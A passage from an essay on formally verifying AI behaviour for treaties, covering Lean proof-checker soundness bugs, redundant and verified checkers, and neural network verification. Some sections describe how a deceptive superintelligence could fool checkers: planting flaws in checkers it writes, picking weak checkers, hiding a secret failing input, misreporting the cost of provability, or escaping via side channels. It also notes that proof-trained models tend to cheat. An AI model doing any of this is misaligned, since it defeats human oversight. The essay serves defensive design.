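| Appel and colleagues' checker | 803, plus 1,865 of axioms and definitions |
| nanoda | Under 5,000 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 |
| HOL4 | 6,000 |
| Coq (now Rocq) | 14,000 |

The figures for HOL Light, Isabelle, HOL4 and Coq come from Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, an old project proposal, so the current kernels will differ in size. Wiedijk puts ordinary production software at around two bugs per thousand lines and NASA's space software at around 0.1. At NASA's rate, a 14,000-line kernel would contain 1.4 bugs on average, and a 700-line kernel would contain 0.07. Only some bugs would let a false proof through, but one such bug would be enough for a prover to cheat.

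In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to build the smallest checker that could still do something useful, in this case check proof-carrying code for the Sparc processor. They avoided all library functions, because an adversary might exploit a bug in one. The program uses only two operating system services, one to read its input and one to quit. In the program, 167 lines check proof steps and another 428 read the axioms and definitions from text. They could have left out those 428 lines by storing the definitions directly as data, but then 1,865 readable lines of axioms and definitions would have become 22,270 numbered entries that no person could check.

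More than half of those 1,865 lines describe what each Sparc instruction does. The rest cover logic, arithmetic, how the instructions are encoded and the meaning of "safe". The recipient has to supply all of these lines, because an AI that could add an axiom or change the definition of "safe" could get a worthless proof accepted. The AI can introduce new concepts inside the proof, since the checker tests each one before using it.

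A small checker usually means long proofs, because the proof has to spell out whatever the checker can't do. Appel and colleagues made an exception only for arithmetic, adding 55 lines so that their checker could work out sums such as 456 + 25 itself. This saved millions of lines of axioms. Lean's designers put much more into the kernel, including general machinery for defining new types of data, which contained the most serious fault of 2026.

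### False proofs in 2026

Earlier in 2026, experts guiding Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, as recommended.

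Three days after that release, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception, but Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that one exists, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

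On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that the proof relied on two unrelated faults, one in the kernel and one in an old version of nanoda. Lean users can define a data type by listing the ways to build its members, and these definitions can be nested. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler form, and in some cases the conversion dropped part of the definition, which then went unchecked. The old nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check, so Kumar's proof could put something there that both checkers accepted.

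Someone else had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. A superintelligence could read such reports and learn from each one how to fool anyone who hadn't yet updated their checker.

The exploit depended on a Lean feature that lets a file run its own programs while Lean processes it, so some people suggested restricting that feature. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad proof by itself, wherever the proof came from.

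Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and they fixed six more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five soundness bugs from that summer, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and one possible soundness bug. Only two of these could have deceived someone who used comparator with the official kernel alone. Another bug hunt led to a second postmortem on 24 August. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people also found bugs in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

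In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), about a fault in Lean that its staff had found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean's editor displayed the blue double check marks that, according to the Lean Language Reference, mean the kernel has accepted a proof. But the list of axioms behind the "theorem" had an extra entry, so anyone who read the list would have noticed that something was wrong.

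Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The known cases come from people who were looking for bugs or wanted to demonstrate one. That is good news about current agents, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do if it could gain from a false proof. Once people started looking with AI, they took only weeks to find several exploitable bugs in a kernel that many experts had trusted for years.

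### Whether a second checker helps

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checking had never proved its worth, and compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case both had failed.

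De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports that nanoda caught all six mistakes found by Selsam's search. This is a weaker answer than it may seem. People found those mistakes by searching the kernel, not by seeing nanoda reject a proof that the kernel had accepted. According to Lean's release notes, some of the six were not soundness bugs, and only one could have got past comparator with the official kernel alone. Running nanoda as well would have blocked that one, and an up-to-date nanoda would also have stopped the Collatz proof.

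Paulson's claim about the past is compatible with de Moura's evidence. Until 2026, few people were trying to deceive a kernel, so a second checker had little to catch. It would have much more to catch under an agreement with a superintelligence.

Paulson argues for building little into the kernel. In set theory or simple type theory, developers assume a few axioms and derive everything else from them, including data types and recursive functions. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in the derived parts can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Systems such as Lean and Rocq build more of this machinery into the kernel. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness.

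A treaty could use both small kernels and stored proofs, although Paulson presents them as alternatives. Metamath already combines a very small set of rules with complete proofs that anyone can recheck. The proofs would be longer, but that seems acceptable when a superintelligence writes them and the checking is automatic.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of three checkers has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.1. If the flaws are independent, the probability that all three have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

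Now suppose there is a 0.02 chance of a single flaw that affects all three. To keep the total for each checker at 0.1, the chance that it has a flaw of its own must be about 0.082. The probability that all three fail is then:

```
0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205
```

This is about 20 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. A fourth checker would lower the result only to about 0.02, and no number of further checkers could bring it below 0.02. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would lower it to about 0.011 with the original three checkers.

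Different checkers can share the same flaws. lean4lean, another Lean checker, had the same nested-definition bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Checkers may also rely on the same export tool or the same compiler, and one AI model may have written several of them. If Lean's logic itself were inconsistent, every correct checker for it would accept a proof of a contradiction.

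At NASA's rate of 0.1 bugs per thousand lines, used here only as an illustration, a 5,000-line checker has a 39% chance of containing at least one bug, and there is about a 6% chance that three independent checkers all contain one. Both numbers overstate the danger, since most bugs don't affect soundness and a single proof would have to get past all three checkers at once, though Kumar's proof did get past two. Against a prover that will find any flaw, one checker with no flaws helps more than several that probably have different ones.

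### Proving that the checker is sound

Breitner considers the real fix to be a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false statement. Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner had already produced one for Coq in the late 1990s, but Wiedijk notes that nobody used it in practice. It had a few hundred lines, while Coq's real kernel had more than ten thousand. In 2006, John Harrison proved a version of HOL Light's kernel correct, but it was too simplified to check existing proofs.

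Mario Carneiro had been working for years on verifying lean4lean, a proof checker for Lean. In late July, with that work unfinished, Breitner asked Claude to build a different kind of checker, one that would justify each of its steps in a simple version of set theory as it ran. This would have justified every proof the checker accepted, though it would not have shown that the checker was sound in general. The program could handle a large part of Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks.

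Its successor, con-leche, needs no such bookkeeping, because its proof covers every possible run in advance. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which each type of data is a set and each accepted theorem is a true statement about those sets. A contradiction can't be true of any sets, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent.

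The con-leche checker is practical, unlike the verified checker for Coq. It checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds using eight parallel threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof concerns con-leche's code, so a fault in Lean's compiler could still cause a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The translation, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same fault. But con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in con-leche's theorem, because it relies on that theorem too.

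Since October, Lean has come with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. One command runs all four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, so that the corruption can't silently change the verdict. Lean's developers maintain a public collection of checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 entries by early December.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

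On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran a series of checks with Claude Code and published the results the same evening in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

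| Check | Result that evening |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axioms behind the theorem | Lean's three standard ones |
| Copy of Lean's mathematical library | Identical to the official one |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| Official kernel, exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted, after five files needed a higher step limit |
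| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Declined to give a verdict |

The axiom check mattered because Alpöge's files use Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the string bug that Trail of Bits found. Comparing the library with the official copy also mattered, because the theorem uses the library's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and an altered library could have changed the theorem's meaning.

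The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. It goes through four questions Buzzard had set out on the Xena blog nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the definition in the library. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and by then the checkers that had examined the proof included con-ron.

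The experts reached this verdict long before anyone could have read the proof, as the humans in a treaty would need to do. But they were checking a famous statement with an established definition, and no one had reason to think Alpöge was trying to deceive them.

The two refusals in the table came from the versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean. They did not support one type definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. This was harmless because the newest con-leche could handle the definition. But a dishonest prover could use features that only the weaker checkers support, and so choose which programs check its proof. Humans would also feel pressure to extend the stricter checkers quickly while an important proof was waiting. They should treat a missing verdict as a rejection and ask the AI to rewrite the proof.

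Proof size may become a problem. The exported Riemann proof is 62 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines and warns that the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. At the same ratios, a billion-line proof would be 3.6 terabytes, and con-leche would need about 3 terabytes of memory and a little over three hours to check it. A government could afford the hardware, but few independent sceptics could, and the de Bruijn criterion is less useful if only one side can run the check.

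### Where the regress stops

Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche, so using it to inspect Claude would break Tegmark and Omohundro's rule against AI-written checkers. However, con-leche has a proof that it works, which people can check instead of trusting Claude. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, but the kernel had soundness bugs only a few months earlier.

Wiedijk acknowledges that a faulty checker might approve a faulty proof of correctness, but considers the chance too small to matter in practice as long as a human is also paying attention. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a bug would have to cause an error on exactly the proof that ought to expose a flaw. But an AI that wrote both a new checker and its soundness proof could hide a weakness in the new checker, then use a bug in the old one to get the false proof accepted. The weakness would remain after people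 had fixed the old bug.

People can defend against this by rechecking the soundness proof with other checkers, and doing so again whenever they fix a bug in one of them. They only have to do this for one program, so the method can be very slow. They might translate the proof into a system as small as Metamath or HOL Light, whose few hundred lines several people could read independently. After that, the faster checker could check everything the superintelligence sends. It would still be wise to have con-leche's successors written by people or by an AI that the superintelligence can't influence, since there would then be fewer hidden weaknesses to catch.

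Somebody still has to read the soundness theorem and check that it means what it appears to mean. If its definitions allowed a contradiction to count as true in the model, the theorem would be valid but guarantee nothing. This is the same problem of adequacy, but for a text that people write once and can study for years.

The remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent. Carneiro's model of Lean's logic uses standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Logicians have worked with such sets for about a century without finding a contradiction. Wiedijk points out that such an assumption takes only a few lines to state, while the program it supports is much longer and more complicated.

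A superintelligence might find a contradiction in Lean's logic that logicians have missed. It could then prove anything in every Lean checker, including the verified ones. Humans could lower this risk by requiring proofs in a weaker system. Whether a program stays below its spending limit is a question about whole numbers, so a proof that it does should rarely need inaccessible cardinals.

### A $256 wager

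Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether an AI will soon deceive Lean's users, and the loser will pay the money to a charity. One predicts that within a year, someone will publish an AI-written proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly misstated theorem.

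This bettor argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on proofs, because Lean can score them automatically, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. After years in computer security, the bettor is also wary of any claim that a system is safe. Attackers have even exploited the physics of memory chips, and programmers have long held contests to write code that misleads its readers.

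The other bettor writes programs that extend Lean, and also expects more bugs and more cheating. The two disagree about how long a false proof would go undetected. An exploit usually works against one way of processing a proof, and Lean programmers can inspect the same proof in many ways. For example, when someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. People can also examine an exported proof without running any of the attacker's code. Still, this bettor worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof.

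When they made the bet, people hoped for a verified Lean checker, but none existed yet. con-leche improves the second bettor's chances, but it does not protect against a misstated theorem.

Both bettors expect some false proofs to get past the software, which matters more for a treaty than who wins the bet. A false theorem does little damage in 48 hours, but an AI program that started running as soon as the checker approved it might do a great deal. The humans could therefore wait a month or two before running an approved program, and pay outsiders to look for flaws in the meantime. The delay would be harmful for urgent updates, but probably acceptable for most of an agreement's terms.

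### A procedure for suspicious proofs

Lean's *Comparator* already includes much of what a cautious recipient would need. It uses one program to isolate untrusted code and another to export the proof, though it leaves nanoda as an option. For an agreement with a superintelligence, the humans could extend this procedure as follows:

1. Put the theorem that the AI must prove in a separate file, which imports only definitions that the humans control.
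2. Ask the AI for an exported proof, not source code. As Sutherland's instructions for the Riemann proof show, a recipient can check such a file without compiling anything. If compiling is unavoidable, do it on an isolated machine and keep only the exported proof.
3. Check the file on a computer that the humans own and that has no network connection. Even a file that contains only data might be able to corrupt the program that reads it.
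4. Use two independent tools to confirm that the AI has proved the humans' theorem and not a similar one.
5. List the axioms that the proof depends on, and refuse it if there are any beyond those the parties agreed.
6. Run the current versions of several checkers. At least one should be verified, and at least one should share no code or design with the others. The humans could also write one and keep it secret, so that the AI can't prepare a proof against it.
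7. Accept the proof only if every checker accepts it. A crash, a timeout or an unsupported feature counts as a refusal until people have found the cause.
8. Keep every accepted proof, and check them all again whenever someone fixes a soundness bug in any of the checkers. If a proof that passed last year now fails, stop the program it vouched for until people know why.

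## Getting a proof about a system that was trained, not written

A proof checker is useless until the AI supplies a proof. In the earlier example, the proof about the payment program relied on the meaning a programmer had given the variable `spent`. But the most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training.

The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as "replace anything negative with 0", and repeats this for each layer. An engineer could prove that the program does this correctly, but the same proof would cover a helpful network and a dangerous one, because they differ only in their weights. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, none with a name or a documented purpose, and nobody knows an invariant that holds from each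 word of a model's output to the next.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a language model, without using its weights, must in the worst case query it on every input the claim covers. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of ten tokens. That is too many to query, so a proof about all of them has to use the network's inner workings.

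People who want a proof could ask for one about the network itself, or settle for one about the ordinary software through which it acts. They could also have the AI write out what it knows as ordinary code and prove things about that.

### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network reads a sensor value x between −1 and 1 and outputs y, the amount of some resource to release. It has two neurons, a and b:

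```
a = max(0, x + 1)
b = max(0, 2x)
y = a − b
```

A treaty term requires that y never exceed 1.5. The simplest way to prove this is bound propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does a. Since 2x lies between −2 and 2, b lies between 0 and 2. The largest possible y therefore seems to be 2 − 0 = 2, which is over the limit.

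The network never actually reaches 2. That figure combines a = 2, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less. One remedy is to split the range of x and bound each piece separately:

```
x from −1 to 0       a ≤ 1      b ≥ 0      so y ≤ 1
x from 0 to 0.5      a ≤ 1.5    b ≥ 0      so y ≤ 1.5
x from 0.5 to 1      a ≤ 2      b ≥ 1      so y ≤ 1
```

These three lines prove the term. Another remedy is to track how a and b depend on x. Because x + 1 is never negative, a is exactly x + 1. b is the larger of 0 and 2x, so it is at least their average, which is x. So y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. This proof needs no splitting and gives a tighter bound.

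The best verifiers put straight lines above and below each neuron's curve, adjust the slopes to tighten the bound, and split the problem where this isn't enough. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a central point plus limited movement along a fixed set of directions. Zonotopes also record when two values move together.

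Splitting takes a lot of computation in large networks, because each neuron that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, just as each "if" can in ordinary code. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true claim.

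### What verifiers can certify

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the main contest between these tools. Each of the 3,373 problems in the regular track was to prove or refute a claim that a network has some property for every input in a given range. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182 by finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on four groups of problems.

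| Network | Learned numbers | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG-16 result shows that size alone doesn't stop these tools from working. But language models are transformers, which are more complicated in structure, and the winner left more than a third of the transformer problems unsettled even though the networks were tiny. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of those problems. The contest can't show whether those proofs were correct, because the problem set's designers had removed most cases with a known violation, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably have lost no points.

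Most of the image problems concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture don't change its label. The sentence filter is closer to something a treaty might require. One version recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the claim to be proved covers a box of such lists that contains known rewordings. The proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

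Verifiers have made much less progress on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives guaranteed bounds on attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier words of a text, in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model dates from 2019 and has 124 million learned numbers. The bounds hold near a handful of sample inputs and apply to an internal step, not to the text GPT-2 produces.

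A verifier's result is also weaker than a formal proof, because people have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that others can check, but call this a longer-term goal. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. A treaty would need a proof about the rounded version, just as the spending limit needed one about 64-bit addition.

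AI is already helping to build these tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI system Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems without a wrong answer.

### Compact proofs

A verifier checks a network without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy without running every input.

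By studying the networks' parameters, the researchers worked out the method the networks had learned. Each network gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most weight. For example, 50 gets about 12 times as much weight as 48.

This explains why a much shorter proof is possible. The network takes a weighted average over its four inputs, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worst one of them would. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs made up of the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and at most one other. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and use a worst-case bound for whatever the approximations leave out.

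| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding linked parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows the same mistake as the two-neuron example, where the bound on y used one value of x for a and another for b. In some variants, the proved accuracy fell below 0.001%, although the networks' actual accuracy had not changed.

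Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". Each approximation introduces a small error, and in practice these errors mostly don't accumulate. But without an explanation of why they don't, the proof has to assume they do, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless. This happened within a single layer, and large models have dozens. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation a human could follow.

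A minimum accuracy is also the wrong kind of guarantee for most treaty terms. A proof that the network never breaks a term would have to account for every input, and a proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might do anything.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies and treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. This newer use is valuable for research, but it doesn't produce guarantees about large models.

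### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues what it calls heuristic arguments, which use a network's structure to estimate its behavior without the certainty of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so testers would need around 10<sup>18</sup> trials to see it once. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million trials in total.

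A proof would have to show that the three conditions are independent, while a heuristic argument can assume they are until somebody points out a connection. The explanation behind a heuristic estimate can be as large and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm has to read it.

So far the method works on very simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They calculated averages, variances and finer statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any inputs. For the same amount of computation, this was sometimes over 100 times as accurate as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, the networks had random weights and had not been trained.

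In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. If the approach fails, he thinks that may well be clear within 6 to 12 months.

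*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited size would have to cover a hidden plan to deceive people while leaving out countless other features, even though neither the plan nor those features improve the network's performance in training. Critics see this as a gap that matters for a treaty.

Another weakness is that ARC's stated goal is estimates that are accurate on average over randomly chosen questions, excluding questions chosen by an adversary. A superintelligence could build a network in which all three conditions hold at once on a single secret input, then supply an explanation that omits the link between them. Heuristic arguments would be safer if humans trained the network and built the explanation alongside it, as ARC hopes to do. For a network supplied by the AI, these arguments can add to people's confidence but can't replace a proof.

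### Proving the software around the network

A network affects the world only through other software, which sends its messages, makes its payments and runs its code. People can demand a proof about that software and treat the network as an unknown that may output anything. In the spending example, the proof that total payments never exceed L holds for every possible sequence of values of `cost`, whether a person, a small network or a superintelligence chose them.

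The size of the network makes no difference to such a proof. Such proofs can cover most terms that people can define from a program's inputs and outputs, such as a compute limit or a shutdown deadline. They can even cover a ban on passing information from A to B, because nothing the network writes can depend on A if the surrounding software never gives the network access to it.

But the software can't evaluate the content of what it lets through. If a term allows 100 messages a day, the proof guarantees no more than 100, but all of them might be lies. A chip design may pass every formal test and still contain a weakness that nobody thought to test for. The AI can also slant its advice without breaking any rule about format or quantity.

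Networks can also act in ways that no software controls. The time a reply takes, the power a processor draws and the heat it gives off can all carry information. A proof about the program's ordinary outputs doesn't cover these side channels, and closing them depends partly on the hardware.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, supports this approach despite these gaps. Dougherty favours one arrangement in which the AI can affect the world only through proof-carrying code. Dougherty expects that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could still escape through side channels, and so regards verified software as one layer of defence among several. It would be most useful in the period when AI is very good at writing proofs but can't yet defeat all the other defences.

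### Exporting knowledge into verified code

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that we stop deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use them to discover algorithms, then have them write those algorithms as ordinary software with a proof. He calls this vericoding. He says that if a scientist found a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than send the scientist along to steer.

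AI has become much better at this within a year:

| Date | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Write code and its proof in Lean, using up to 50 model calls | 95% |
| November 2025 | Write code and its proof in Dafny | 82% |
| November 2025 | Write code and its proof in Rust | 44% |
| November 2025 | Write code and its proof in Lean | 27% |
| November 2025 | Prove that existing code meets its specification | 96% |

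The newest figure is from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), in which Yao gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications. The others are from Tegmark, who reports that the rate for existing code was 68% a year earlier.

The two Lean figures are not directly comparable, because Yao used only part of the earlier benchmark and a different set-up. When Yao repeated the original test on newer models from US companies, without extended reasoning, they did about as well as the older ones. The large improvement came when a model could search Lean's mathematical library, read the checker's error messages and try again. This result is encouraging for a treaty, because a superintelligence could try any number of times and the humans would see only the attempt that passed.

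These tasks come with a specification already written, and Yao thinks the field now needs harder tasks based on modern code. Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are working on a real example, the messaging app Signal.

It is less clear how much of a superintelligence's ability could be moved into code. All of it could in a trivial sense, since the AI could write a program that lists its weights and multiplies them in the right order. But proving things about this program would be exactly as hard as proving them about the network. Moving the ability into code is useful only if the code has parts and purposes that a proof can refer to.

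Navigation, scheduling and data compression are good candidates because people can state what a correct result is. Recognizing faces and writing tactful letters are poor ones, since nobody has a formal definition of success and the skills may consist of millions of small regularities with no simpler description. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognizing objects in pictures, and learned networks then did far better.

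Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent minds can export a larger share of their knowledge. Cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs. This seems plausible, but two examples are weak evidence. Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge a mind can't export may grow too. A mind that can export 20% of 100 units leaves 80 behind, and one that can export 60% of 1,000 units leaves 400.

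While the superintelligence looks for algorithms and exports them as code, its own network is running without a proof, so people would need verified software to contain it. They would also have to write specifications strict enough that the AI couldn't choose an algorithm with a harmful side effect. Vericoding therefore limits where people have to deal with an unproved network, but doesn't eliminate the need to.

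### Is proving the network itself a dead end?

Dougherty calls proving things about the learned part of a system a nonstarter, at least for the years that matter. He regards the work on compact proofs as close to a negative result, because even for a toy task and a toy transformer, the computation needed for a useful proof grew almost as the cube of the model's size. He adds that people who build verifiers have made steady progress on image classifiers but haven't made a comparably serious effort on transformers.

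The computation required seems less of a problem than this suggests. In Gross and colleagues' 95.3% proof, the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, that gives about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, far fewer than it takes to train a large model. But the argument works only for one layer and one simple task. With more layers, the errors compound, and there is no formal statement to prove for most of what a language model does.

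There are still reasons to keep pursuing proofs about trained networks. Proofs about the surrounding software can't rule out deception in the messages that the software permits, so a guarantee against it, if one is possible, will have to come from a proof about the network itself. Researchers can already prove properties of small networks with precise jobs, such as aircraft collision avoidance, and these networks could serve as parts of the verified software. The designers of the sentence filter suggest using such networks to screen the inputs to larger models. Christiano also notes that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they found in computations.

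Dougherty is probably right that nobody should base an agreement on expecting a proof about a whole frontier model. But research on the question takes few resources compared with what a success would be worth, and AI can now do much of it.

### What a much stronger prover could change

The best human efforts may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could prove. It might work out why errors don't compound, or find structure in a network where people see only noise.

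But some claims about networks probably have no short proof. For one set of problems in Ladner and colleagues' contest, for example, the designer turned logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into networks, so that each network breaks its rule exactly when its puzzle has a solution. Any solution is a short proof of the violation, but if there is none, a proof has to rule out as many as 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, so shortcuts exist at this size. But if every safe network had a short proof of safety, every unsolvable puzzle would have a short proof that it is unsolvable, and most computer scientists believe that some do not.

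A network may also be safe for no particular reason. Suppose it has 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs and its outputs behave like random numbers, each with a 10<sup>−40</sup> chance of exceeding a limit. The chance that any output exceeds the limit is about one in 10 billion. A heuristic argument could give this estimate immediately, but the shortest proof that none does might have to go through the inputs one by one. With an interactive proof, humans would not have to read all of that, but with the known methods the AI would still have to do an enormous amount of work to answer their questions.

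A superintelligence can get around this problem in a way that human researchers usually can't, by training a new network with the proof in mind instead of proving things about the one it already has. People already do this on a small scale, but the resulting networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be easier for verifiers to check. The best of these labels about 85% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. When the designers required robustness to changes four times as large, accuracy fell below 58%, and the verifier could certify only about 35% of the pictures.

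A superintelligence could presumably make networks provable with a much smaller loss of ability than this. Humans would have no independent way of knowing how much smaller, and an AI that preferred not to be bound would have good reason to tell them that the loss was too great.

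## Showing that the machine that runs is the one that was proved

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of it, and a running machine contains much more than the program. A compiler turns the source code into processor instructions, and supporting code called a runtime manages the program's memory and files. Below these are the operating system, the processor and the physical chip. A fault in any of them could make the machine do something the proof rules out. Even without faults, the AI could submit one program for checking and run another.

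### From source code to machine code

The best-known operating system with a proof is seL4, a microkernel that does only the most basic jobs, such as keeping programs apart. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code does what the specification describes. Klein et al. (2014) report that testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and that the proof found another 144. Most were slips such as typos and misreadings of the specification. The project cost $362 per line of code, and Klein et al. estimate that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line now that the tools exist.

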